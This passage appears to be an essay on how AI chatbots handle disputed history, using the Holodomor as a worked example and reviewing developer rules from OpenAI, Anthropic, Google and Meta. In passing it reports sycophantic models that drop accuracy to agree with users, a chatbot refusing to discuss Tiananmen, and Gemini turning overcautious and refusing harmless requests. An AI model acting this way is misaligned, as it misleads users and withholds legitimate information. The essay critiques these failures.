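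The public-values test works slightly better for Hiroshima than for the Armenian case, because part of the disagreement is moral. Some people might say that a commitment to basic rights rules out bombing a city full of civilians, while others who share that commitment point to the people who would have died in a longer war, including civilians in the countries that Japan still occupied. The test can't address the historical question of why Japan surrendered.

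### Open questions inside settled ones

Historians agree that Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, but they disagree about how and when the Nazi leadership decided to do it. Lucy Dawidowicz took the "intentionalist" view, tracing the plan back to Hitler's ideas in the 1920s. Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen argued instead that the policy grew out of improvisation and rivalry among Nazi officials, a view others labeled "functionalist".

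Most later historians have accepted parts of each side's account, and the debate is now about dates. Christopher Browning places the key decisions about Europe's Jews between the summer and October of 1941, when Germany seemed to be winning in the Soviet Union. Christian Gerlach puts the decision in December 1941, when Hitler spoke to party leaders the day after declaring war on the United States. Peter Longerich doubts that there was a single decision and describes a series of escalations that continued into 1942.

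Historians can disagree about when Hitler decided on the Holocaust because no written order from him for the whole program survives, and he may never have given one in writing. They have to infer the decision from diaries, speeches, transport plans and the spread of the killing. Historians on every side of this debate accept the same established murders, and by the end of 1941 German units and their helpers had already shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in Soviet territory. Deniers nonetheless present the lack of a written order as a gap in the evidence for the Holocaust.

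Rob Martinelle, who trains teachers, makes a related distinction in Boston University's *When Schools Require the Teaching of “Opposing” Viewpoints*. He would treat the Holocaust as closed but leave open how people should have resisted it or how a country should atone for it. Mass death in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 is also established, but scholars still disagree about whether to call it genocide. As with Nanjing, "open" and "settled" fit particular questions better than whole events.

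The philosopher Emily Robertson sorts disputes by who is disagreeing, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's notes on her work. Experts may disagree with a large part of the public or only with one another, and controversy is greatest when experts are divided on an emotional matter of public concern. The Armenian case is close to the first kind, except that experts disagree with a state rather than the public. The timing of the Nazi decision is mostly an argument among experts. Hiroshima also divides experts, but it is an emotional matter of public concern as well. If a chatbot just calls all three "controversial", the user doesn't learn who disagrees in each case.

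### How questions change status

Hess describes an issue that is moving from open to settled, or back again, as "in the tip." Same-sex marriage in the United States was tipping toward settled when Hess and McAvoy published their book in 2015. Hess's *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education* cites women's right to vote as an issue that had once divided Americans but no longer did.

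Unlike these policy questions, which move between open and settled as people change their minds, questions of historical fact should move when the evidence changes. In 1943, German forces announced that they had found mass graves of Polish officers in the forest of Katyn. The Soviet government blamed the Germans until 1990, when it admitted responsibility. Two years later, Russia released the March 1940 order in which the Soviet leadership approved the killings. Presenting Katyn as a dispute between two national accounts is now decades out of date, but a language model could do so if its training text included enough books from before 1990.

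The people who decide which questions are open have their own opinions, which can influence the decision. Hess describes a teacher, a member of Amnesty International, who denied that the death penalty was a legitimate controversy and taught that there was one right answer. Other teachers avoided *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion decision, because they felt too strongly about abortion to teach it fairly. People who write instructions for chatbots have convictions too, and they should worry that these could lead them to present a single account or avoid the subject.

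### One story, inquiry, or two columns

An open question can be presented in several ways. In a 2000 essay, the Canadian scholar Peter Seixas described three approaches schools can take to conflicting histories. They can teach the best available story, usually the nation's, so that students share a common past. They can teach history as a discipline, giving students rival accounts along with the documents and asking which account the evidence supports better. Or they can take what Seixas called a postmodern approach, in which students compare the narratives and ask what purposes each serves for the group that tells it.

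Teaching a single story works tolerably for settled questions but oversimplifies open ones. Setting narratives side by side shows well what each group believes and why it matters to them, but it gives students no way to choose when two narratives contradict each other on a point of fact. Disciplined inquiry can handle both settled and open questions, but it is harder to teach.

*Side by Side* is the best-known attempt to use parallel narratives. The Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On and the Palestinian education scholar Sami Adwan brought together history teachers from both peoples in the early 2000s, during the second intifada. The teachers wrote booklets with the Israeli narrative on one side of the page, the Palestinian narrative on the other, and blank space between them for pupils' notes. The war of 1948 appears as the War of Independence in one column and as the Nakba, or catastrophe,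 in the other. An English edition came out as a book in 2012.

The booklets never became ordinary textbooks. In 2010 Israel's education ministry ordered Sha'ar HaNegev, a high school in southern Israel, to stop using them, and the Palestinian Authority did not adopt them either. These decisions show how officials felt about the other side's story, but they are little evidence of whether the method works. Getting teachers to write the two accounts together during a violent conflict was an achievement.

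The two-column format has weaknesses. When the columns disagree about why Palestinians left their homes in 1948, pupils also need to know what historians such as Benny Morris found in the archives about expulsions and flight from the fighting. That evidence could go in the blank space in the middle of the page. Two columns also leave little room for Israelis and Palestinians who reject their own side's official version. Using this layout for the Armenian genocide, with the Turkish government's account in one column and the Armenians' in the other, would create false balance.

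### What balance does to readers

Experiments have measured the effect of false balance on readers, though mostly with scientific topics. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, presented only one side, or covered an unrelated topic. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided accounted statistically for the lower certainty.

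Telling readers how many experts are on each side may not fix this. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the approach in 2016, using questions on which a panel of experts either largely agreed or split. Every participant saw the full count of experts for and against, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall, were worse at telling the high-consensus questions from the others, and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

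In an experiment with 714 Americans, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) found that an article giving climate scientists and contrarians an equal voice lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement. Telling readers beforehand about the consensus, or about the misleading technique, largely removed the effect. Stating early where the experts stand may therefore help readers more than quoting both sides and adding a count of the experts on each.

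None of these studies used a historical dispute, and people may think about historians differently than they do about doctors or climate scientists. A reader might already assume that historians always disagree, so a balanced answer would lower their certainty less. Still, Koehler's result gives some reason to expect that a chatbot's answer giving both sides equal weight on a settled atrocity would mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true.

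### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia handles this problem with a rule called due weight, which requires articles to represent the significant views published in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the general public or among editors doesn't count. An old rule of thumb from Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, is that editors should be able to support a majority view with standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. The views of a tiny minority don't belong in the main article. Wikipedia's example is that the article on the Earth need not discuss the modern belief that it is flat.

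Wikipedia's due weight rule gives sensible results for history. The English article on the Armenian genocide states as fact that it was a genocide and describes the Turkish government's position as denial, while the coverage of Hiroshima gives substantial space to historians who disagree with each other. Due weight is a better model for a chatbot than equal space. Some AI developers have written their own rules for weighing views.

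But the rule gives views space in proportion to what reliable sources have published, and editors have to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's Romanian and Turkish editors can follow it conscientiously and still write opposite accounts, because they rely on different national historians. The rule also gives less space to the views of people who were kept from publishing.

### Who gets to make a consensus?

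That last point leads to a serious objection to everything above. Historians can only agree about the evidence that reaches them, and those with power strongly influence which evidence survives and who gets paid to study it. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history when people make sources, assemble archives, write narratives and decide what mattered.

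In the early twentieth century, leading American historians broadly agreed that Reconstruction, the attempt to rebuild the South after the Civil War that included giving Black men the vote, had been a disaster of corruption and misrule. In *Black Reconstruction* (1935), the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois challenged their racism and their use of evidence. The profession's leading journal did not review the book. Decades later, historians accepted much of his argument. A chatbot in 1930 that gave due weight to the sources then considered reliable would have confidently repeated the earlier historians' mistakes.

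Kenya is a more recent example. Caroline Elkins drew on interviews with survivors for her 2005 book on British detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, and critics attacked her reliance on oral testimony. In 2011, during a lawsuit by former detainees, the British government admitted that it held thousands of unreleased files from its former colonies. The files supported much of what the survivors had said about systematic abuse. This evidence had been missing from the public archive because officials had hidden some records and burned others.

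Bertucio raises a philosophical version of this worry. Dearden defined "reason" as the knowledge and critical standards a society has developed. If so, Bertucio argues, calling a view unreasonable may only mean that the dominant people in that society reject it, and Hand's test becomes the same as Bailey's. Dearden admitted that serious people can disagree over whether something is controversial. Camicia studied such a case in the northwestern United States in *Deciding What Is a Controversial Issue*. Teachers and administrators said the wartime internment of Japanese Americans was clearly wrong and not controversial, but a small group of activists disputed this. Hand answers that conscientious reasoners do agree on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio finds this far too optimistic about abortion or torture, though he grants that Dearden's view causes less trouble for empirical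 questions.

Du Bois argued that the accepted account was false, not that his own should be presented beside it. Later historians vindicated him with plantation records, government files and the testimony of freed people. The Kenyan survivors likewise won a hearing because supporting evidence turned up. In both cases, ordinary historical methods exposed the mistakes. These cases show that a consensus can be wrong, but not that every rejected account deserves equal standing.

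They also suggest judging a consensus by whether dissenters could have seen the archives, held jobs and published. Agreement among Soviet historians about Katyn was very weak evidence, because contradicting the official line could end a career or worse. The consensus on the Armenian genocide looks much stronger by this standard, because it includes scholars from many countries with different loyalties, even some from Turkey, where prosecutors have charged writers who discussed the killings.

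This check works less well where one side left few documents or the other side destroyed them. A historian of a colonial war may have ten shelves of officers' reports and nothing written by the villagers. If all the historians who have read those reports agree, their agreement may only reflect what the officers chose to record. "The surviving records contain little about this" is then a more accurate answer than "historians agree", and the villagers' descendants may know things that are missing from the reports.

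## What does a good answer to a disputed historical question look like?

Users rarely separate the settled parts of a subject from the open ones when they ask about it. For example, someone may ask a chatbot, "Was the Soviet famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine a genocide?" Ukrainians call this famine the Holodomor, from words that mean killing by starvation.

A good answer to a disputed historical question states the settled facts first, attributes each disputed position to the people who hold it, gives the evidence they disagree about, and says what would change the assessment. This standard is a proposal assembled from research on how historians read documents and how false balance misleads readers. Historians have not agreed on it as a rule, and the experiments on false balance did not test answers written this way.

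### What is settled

Historians agree that millions of people starved and that Soviet policy was largely responsible. In late 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms, where officials could more easily take grain for the cities and for export. Harvests fell short in 1931 and 1932, but officials kept collecting grain. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2021) describes how they seized all the food in villages that missed their quotas. In January 1933 Moscow also closed borders to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, a neighboring grain region where many Ukrainians lived.

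Ukraine had about 20 percent of the Soviet population but at least 40 percent of the famine deaths, according to Naumenko in *Stalin's Famine*. The Kazakhs lost even more in proportion to their numbers, between a quarter and a third of their people.

Scholars who disagree about whether to call the famine in Ukraine a genocide mostly accept these facts. Anne Applebaum argues in *Red Famine* (2017) that Stalin deliberately deepened the famine. Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian of the Soviet peasantry, thinks he wanted as much grain as he could get and did not set out to kill millions. Naimark (2018), in *Applebaum, Fitzpatrick and the Genocide Question*, doubts that the two would differ much on the facts.

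Scholars still disagree about the role of the weather. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote a standard history of the famine, blame it for much of the fall in the harvest and insist that there was a real shortage of grain. Naumenko replies that the 1932 harvest was almost twice as large as the 1921 harvest and about the same as the 1936 harvest, after which there was no mass starvation. Bad weather may have reduced the harvest, but it can't explain deaths on this scale.

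### What is estimated

In a talk summarized in the University of Alberta's *Oleh Wolowyna Measuring Mortality in the Holodomor*, the demographer Oleh Wolowyna said that virtually all scholarly estimates of famine deaths in Ukraine fall between 2.6 and 5 million. Two teams of demographers arrived at 2.6 million and 3.9 million, and *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* traces most of the gap to their assumptions about emigration. Demographers estimate deaths by comparing the population before and after a famine. People who emigrated are missing from the later count too, so the more emigration a team assumes, the fewer deaths it estimates.

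Totals also depend on what people count. *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) estimates 3.9 million deaths and 0.6 million births that never happened, for a total of 4.5 million "losses". Wolowyna explained that one Kyiv historian reaches seven million by adding other population losses to an older estimate of famine deaths. Seven million is also a widely cited toll for the whole Soviet Union, so a careless writer or a model can easily attribute it to Ukraine alone.

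### What is open

The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts meant to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Social classes are not on that list. Whether the famine meets the definition therefore depends largely on whether the peasants died because they were Ukrainians or because they were peasants, a question Gilley (2017) raises in a review of Applebaum's book.

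Naimark argues that the famine in Ukraine was genocide. He concedes that there is little unambiguous evidence of Stalin stating an intent to commit genocide, but points out that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia inferred intent from events. He likewise infers Stalin's intent from measures applied almost only to Ukraine, such as denying relief and sending starving peasants back to their villages. The regime was also attacking Ukrainian intellectuals at the time, and Stalin privately blamed the peasants for their own hunger.

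Ronald Suny, who has written a history of the Armenian genocide and accepts that term for it, rejects the term for the Ukrainian famine. In *Debating Famine and Genocide* (2018), he argues that the government wanted grain and that the deaths followed from brutal policies, and he calls the famine a crime against humanity. He adds that the state could have destroyed the Ukrainians but did not come close to doing so, and that it eventually sent grain. This relief is weak evidence of good intentions, since the grain that Markevich and colleagues could trace amounted to only about 2 percent of Ukraine's 1932 harvest.

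A statistical study by Markevich and colleagues has changed the debate over the Soviet famine of 1932–33 more than any argument over definitions. They compared provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus and found that, where harvests were similar, death rates were higher in provinces with more Ukrainians, even outside Ukraine. Naumenko puts the difference between a province with no Ukrainians and an entirely Ukrainian one at 50 deaths per 1,000 people, when normal mortality was around 20. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas. No such pattern appears in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so long-standing features of Ukrainian culture are an unlikely explanation. The researchers had to infer victims' ethnicity from where they died, because no records give deaths by ethnicity. Even so, their findings are hard to reconcile with the view that Ukrainians died in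 greater numbers only because they lived in grain-growing areas.

The motive is harder to establish. An earlier version of the study, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, described the evidence as consistent with targeting Ukrainians to control grain, "rather than an intent to exterminate" them. Naumenko writes that statistics can't show whether Stalin or local officials were responsible for the bias, and that there is no "smoking gun" document.

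Even if Naimark and Suny agreed that Stalin singled out Ukrainians to get their grain and break their resistance, knowing that huge numbers would die, Naimark would call that genocide and Suny would not. Part of their disagreement is therefore about the word. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined it, gave it a broader meaning than it has in the Convention. Ukraine's 2025 statement to the OSCE, a European security organization, quotes him describing the Holodomor as the destruction "not of individuals only, but of a culture and a nation". The historian Timothy Snyder believes the famine was genocide but finds the term too problematic to be useful in such debates.

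### What parliaments have decided

By November 2026, 32 countries had recognized the Holodomor famine as genocide, more than half of them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *How many countries have recognized the Holodomor as genocide?* (2026). They include Canada, Australia, Poland and Germany. The European Parliament also recognized it as genocide in December 2022. Russia calls the famine a tragedy of the whole Soviet Union.

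These votes record what legislators decided, often out of sympathy with Ukraine, and add nothing to the evidence about 1932. Vladimir Putin's actions are also poor evidence of Stalin's intentions, though The Bulwark's *The Holodomor, 90 Years Later* argues that Russia's conduct in the present war makes the genocide view "more credible and more compelling". Russia's refusal to recognize a genocide is equally poor evidence that there wasn't one.

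Court rulings are closer to historical findings, because judges examine evidence. In 2010 a Kyiv appeals court found that Soviet leaders, all dead by then, had organized a genocide. Global Challenges' *Is the Holodomor Recognised as a Genocide?* (2025) notes that neither the United Nations nor the International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued a binding ruling. The ICC can't, because it has no jurisdiction over crimes committed before 2002.

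### Three answers

A flattened answer to the question might read:

> Yes. In the Holodomor, Stalin deliberately starved seven million Ukrainians to death. More than thirty countries have recognized it as genocide.

Some serious scholars would say "yes", but this answer doesn't mention that others disagree. The next sentence presents the disputed intent as a fact and gives a death toll well above the scholarly range. The last sentence treats votes as proof. It would be just as easy to write an oversimplified "no" that described the famine as the unfortunate result of bad planning.

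A falsely balanced answer might read:

> Historians are divided about the famine. Some believe Stalin starved Ukraine on purpose, while others blame drought and say the death toll has been exaggerated. Ukraine calls it genocide and Russia calls it a shared tragedy, so the answer depends on your perspective.

Historians disagree about whether the famine was genocide, but the opening sentence makes the whole famine sound disputed. The second sentence offers only a deliberate plan or a natural disaster, which leaves out Suny's position that the state caused the famine and committed a crime without intending to destroy the Ukrainians. That sentence also suggests that the deaths themselves are in doubt. The last sentence presents the views of two governments instead of those of scholars, so readers can choose between them only by loyalty.

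People often confuse "man-made" with "intended", but a famine that results from policy is man-made whether or not anyone intended it. For example, *SocialHarmBench (2025)*, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, includes a request for a documentary script that portrays a famine as an unintended result of Soviet policy rather than as man-made.

A good answer might read:

> Millions starved in the Soviet Union in 1932–33, including roughly 2.6 to 5 million in Ukraine, and government policy was the main cause. Officials took grain from starving villages and stopped peasants from leaving to find food. Scholars disagree about whether this was genocide, which in international law requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Norman Naimark and most genocide scholars think it was. Naimark points to especially harsh measures in Ukraine and to the attack on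 Ukrainian intellectuals at the same time. Most historians of the Soviet Union are reluctant to use the word. Ronald Suny, for example, argues that Stalin was trying to get grain, and calls the famine a crime against humanity instead. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to destroy the Ukrainians. Records of what he and his deputies expected the grain seizures to do could strengthen either case.

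The first two sentences would be true whether or not the famine was a genocide. They come first so that a reader who stops there still knows that the famine happened and who was responsible. The range shows that the death toll is an estimate. The legal definition narrows the dispute to intent, so that readers don't come to doubt the deaths as well.

Unlike the falsely balanced answer, this one names scholars rather than governments. As The Bulwark points out, Russian officials sometimes argue that Stalin attacked peasants as a class, and respected historians do too. Attributing this argument only to Russia would make Suny's view look like propaganda. The claim about what most scholars think comes from Naimark. His admission that most Soviet historians resist the term "genocide" is fairly credible because he is arguing for it.

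The sentences on Naimark and Suny give reasons as well as conclusions, so the user can ask about the harsh measures or grain quotas and check those reasons. The missing order appears near the end because, as Naimark admits, it limits his case without refuting it. The last sentence describes the kind of discovery that would matter. A document showing that Stalin wanted fewer Ukrainians would support Naimark, while one showing that he had badly overestimated the harvest would support Suny.

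### Shorter answers, children and pushback

If the user wants one sentence, the model can answer, "Soviet policy caused a famine that killed millions of Ukrainians, but scholars disagree about whether Stalin's government meant to destroy them as a people, as the legal definition of genocide requires." This drops the names and most of the evidence but keeps the settled facts and the exact point in dispute. "Scholars disagree about whether the Holodomor was a genocide" is shorter and true, but it leaves out who caused the deaths.

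A ten-year-old needs simpler words and the same facts:

> A long time ago, the rulers of the Soviet Union took so much food from farmers in Ukraine that millions of people died of hunger. They kept taking food even when they knew people were starving. That was a terrible thing to do. Historians still argue about whether the rulers wanted to destroy the Ukrainian people, or wanted the grain and didn't care who died. If they wanted to destroy the Ukrainians, it was a genocide.

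Telling a child that "there wasn't enough food" sanitizes what happened, because it leaves out the people who took the food.

Other users will push back, perhaps by writing, "That's Kremlin propaganda. Everyone knows it was genocide." Models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy, and a sycophantic model would apologize and switch to "yes". A better reply would acknowledge that many scholars share the user's view and that Soviet responsibility for the deaths is not in doubt. It would then repeat that the disagreement is about intent and ask what evidence the user has in mind. Another user might call the famine a Western invention. The reply to that user could differ in tone but should give the same facts.

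New evidence should change the answer. If the user cites the finding that Ukrainians died at higher rates than their neighbors even where harvests were similar, the model should say that this is strong evidence against geography alone explaining the deaths, and that it makes deliberate targeting more likely. But it should also say that the finding does not show whether the aim was to destroy Ukrainians or to control their grain. This moves the answer some way toward the user's position, as far as the evidence supports.

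Some evidence deserves less weight, and a document that looks official needs sourcing like any other. A user might cite a book published in Kyiv in 2021, with material from a criminal investigation, that puts the number of Ukrainian dead at 10.5 million. The *Book Review* of a later edition, in the Polish journal *AREI*, reports that scholars found the book had misrepresented its sources and that leading researchers protested in an open letter. The model should explain this and keep its estimate.

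### Other ways to answer

Declining to judge has some appeal for a company with users in both Kyiv and Moscow, and a model that knows little about an event should admit it. The good answer above never says yes or no, but it withholds judgment only on intent. A model that refuses to discuss the subject at all also withholds the facts that nobody competent disputes, and may leave the user to find them on a less reliable website.

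Giving the single best-supported account is a more serious alternative. It is short and clear, and it is right for settled questions. But on whether the Holodomor was a genocide, which account is best supported depends on which experts one counts, since genocide scholars and Soviet historians lean in different directions. People can and should argue for one answer. Shandra and Ben (2026) argue in *Was the Holodomor a genocide?* that it was, under their own names and in a Ukrainian publication, and readers can take that into account. A chatbot's verdict has no such author, and the same few models would repeat it to millions of people. If a user asks which side has the better case, the model could still offer a judgment, provided it gives the evidence first and labels the judgment as its own.

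Listing perspectives suits questions about memory, such as why the famine matters so much in Ukraine today. It works badly for questions of fact, because a list doesn't show how well the evidence supports each view. Lists also leave people out, and one that sets a Ukrainian view against a Russian one will probably omit the Kazakhs.

Finally, a model could fit its answer to the user's community. One reason to do this is decency. *The Holodomor of 1932–1933 in Memory Politics during the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Latysh, 2024) describes the famine's key place in Ukraine's politics of memory, and a woman whose grandparents starved should not have to read a lecture on legal definitions first. A model can adjust its tone, its examples and the order of its points. But if it adjusts the facts, a Russian user may get the Russian government's account and never learn of any other.

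People within a community also disagree. Ukrainian scholars were among those who rejected the 10.5 million figure, and the book's promoters called several of them a Kremlin "fifth column". A model that tried to give Ukrainians "the Ukrainian view" would have to pick a side in that dispute.

### Is the standard too long, or too academic?

Most people who ask a chatbot about the famine want a quick answer. The good answer is about 150 words long, and the one-sentence version is 31. The standard mainly concerns what to keep when space is short, and the user can always ask for more. But readers of a short answer may remember only that "scholars disagree", much as readers in Derek Koehler's experiment underestimated agreement among experts after reading a comment from each side. Putting the settled facts in the main clause should help, but someone would need to test this on readers to be sure.

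The other objection is that the standard imposes university norms on people who have their own ways of knowing the past. Universities have missed things. The Soviet regime disliked the results of the 1937 census and imprisoned or killed demographers who had worked on it, and for decades people outside the Soviet academy preserved knowledge of the famine. In 1942 S. Sosnovy published an estimate of 4.8 million deaths, which a Ukrainian newspaper in West Germany reprinted in 1950. The estimate falls within the range that scholars accept today, but a model that used only academic journals would have missed it.

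Memory can also mislead. Markevich and colleagues cite a study finding that people in parts of Ukraine that had worse weather during the famine are now more likely to blame Soviet policy for it. Families and journalists, as well as professors, ask who is speaking and how they know, and these questions apply to both a grandmother's story and a secret police report.

The standard does impose one assumption, that evidence should decide what happened and what Stalin intended, however much the answer matters to a community. Someone who believes that a people's memory should settle questions about its own past will not accept that. A model can tell such a user that many Ukrainians regard the famine as genocide, and explain why, but it can't present their conviction as proof of what Stalin intended.

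## What do AI developers and governments require of models on disputed history?

Several companies that build chatbots have published rules on how their models should handle controversial subjects, and the American and Chinese governments have also made demands. These rules are mostly meant for current politics, so applying them to a famine or a massacre takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

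The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to match this description but admits that they do not yet fully do so.

Under the version of October 27, 2025, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention among them in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". These rules are close to the distinction between open and settled questions. The company also forbids models from steering users by emphasizing some viewpoints and omitting others, which covers deliberate flattening.

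Some of the smaller rules also suit history. Models should give uncertain quantities as round numbers or ranges. When a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "100-150" and counts "127" as a violation. By that standard, a bare figure of 300,000 dead in Nanjing would be a violation. A list of questions that may have no definitive answer includes historical counterfactuals, and whether Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bomb is one such counterfactual. The facts in an answer also shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

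In another section, "No topic is off limits", OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese government crushed pro-democracy protests in June 1989, killing hundreds and possibly thousands of people in Beijing. The approved answer describes "protests and massacre" and explains that China censors the subject. One of the two bad answers is a refusal in the same words that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot used in January 2025. The other describes the square's monuments and national celebrations. It may contain no false statement, but it never mentions 1989, which is what the user was asking about.

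The Spec also covers requests for one side of an argument. If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write one. The approved answer first states that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths through forced collectivization, purges and the gulag, then makes the argument, starting with industrialization. OpenAI treats a refusal as a violation. This seems right, since a student may need to understand why many Russians still admire Stalin, and the opening sentence keeps the argument from becoming a denial of those deaths.

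### When acceptance and evidence disagree

What most people accept usually matches the evidence, as it does for the Earth being round. But a government that denies a crime can change what people accept without changing the evidence. In a survey that the Istanbul think tank EDAM published in January 2015, only about 9 percent of Turks thought their government should apologize for the deaths of 1915 and call them genocide. A model that went by what people in Turkey accept would spend most of its answer on the government's account, even though going by the evidence would mean spending most of it on the genocide.

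OpenAI's formula doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should prevail when they conflict, or whether acceptance means by historians, the public, or people in the user's country. Its two halves resemble Charles Bailey's test for controversy, which depends on whether people disagree, and Michael Hand's, which depends on the evidence.

Other passages favor evidence. On factual questions, OpenAI wants models to rely on reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. The Tiananmen example also favors evidence, because the approved answer mentions that many younger Chinese have never heard of the massacre but doesn't treat this as a reason to doubt it. The most sensible reading is that models should rely on evidence to determine what happened, and consider whether an account is accepted only when the evidence is unclear. But a model has to infer this,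 and one trained on a lot of text repeating a state's denial could easily infer something else.

Wikipedia avoids part of the problem by ignoring how popular a view is with the general public. OpenAI could do the same by counting a view's acceptance only among people who have studied the evidence and are free to say what they found. This rule would still have given too little weight to W. E. B. Du Bois's history of Reconstruction when it was published in 1935, because few historians accepted it then.

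### Who can switch the rules off

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system-level instructions, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which a model can set aside based on context alone. The objectivity rule has only user-level authority, so a developer can override it. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction.

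In the same way, a publisher could build a history tutor that gives schoolchildren only a ministry's version of 1915. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, so it might act against the publisher, but the model would probably comply in the meantime. ChatGPT itself has more protection, because third parties may not customize it in ways that introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

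Local law is a harder problem. OpenAI allows adaptations of ChatGPT to a country to override guidelines, including "No topic is off limits", but nothing stronger except to comply with the law. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and since 2014 Russia has punished people for spreading "knowingly false information" about Soviet conduct in the Second World War, under a law that prosecutors can use against accurate history. OpenAI's exception doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but a notice in the reply would help more, since few users will read a policy document to find out what an answer about 1939 left out.

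### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of August 18, 2026, which clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The notes don't elaborate, but false and unsupported premises about history call for different replies. "Why did Ukraine stage the Bucha massacre?" has a false premise, and a model should say that Russian troops killed the civilians there, not that the matter is disputed. "Why did the British fire first at Lexington?" has an unsupported premise, and a model should explain that witness accounts conflict.

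A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and organizes the guidance around five values. Two of them bear on history. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Human agency is a reason to give users the evidence behind a conclusion so that they can judge it.

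In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking of instructions is basically unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples from history have the same weakness. Hardly anyone free of Chinese censorship would defend a refusal to discuss Tiananmen, and Stalin's responsibility for millions of deaths is settled. A worked answer on whether the Holodomor was genocide would be more useful, because a model would have to separate the established deaths from the disputed intent.

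### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules, but the two companies want much the same behavior on disputed subjects.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths." Claude should hold back mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

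This is a better rule for history than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on public acceptance. The Turkish government's objections to the word "genocide" don't by themselves give Claude a reason to hold back. But the rule does depend on who counts as reasonable and informed, which Anthropic leaves to the model. If Claude decided that Guenter Lewy and a few others were enough to make the Armenian genocide an open question, it would be following the text but ignoring the evidence against them.

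The constitution's passage on honesty forbids creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. That would rule out the description of Tiananmen Square as a place of monuments and parades. Anthropic also writes that seeking the truth can take courage and may mean disagreeing with experts. This is good advice when the experts are wrong, as the leading historians of Reconstruction were, but a model that follows it carelessly could cast doubt on well-established facts.

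The advice to use neutral words is also risky, because models may treat a strong word as loaded even when the established facts justify it. "Nanjing Incident" sounds more neutral than "Nanjing Massacre" only because it leaves out the killing. OpenAI likewise tells models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics, but uses the word "massacre" in its own Tiananmen answer. OpenAI was right to use it, since soldiers shot large numbers of unarmed people.

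### Other developers

Google has published a shorter account of how its Gemini chatbot should behave. Gemini should reflect a range of viewpoints on matters that primary or authoritative sources can't settle. Google also bans factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. An answer that understated a famine's death toll by half would not obviously break that rule.

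When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue." This goal suits the debate over the bombing of Hiroshima, although historians hold more than two positions on it. Taken literally, the goal would produce false balance on the Katyn massacre, because one side was a Soviet cover story.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini. When users asked for a German soldier in 1943, it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew popes, Vikings and American founding fathers whose race or sex did not match the historical record. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

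The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the program to show a range of people because users around the world might not want every footballer or dog walker to look the same, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable". Google restored the program's ability to generate images of people that August, with a newer model.

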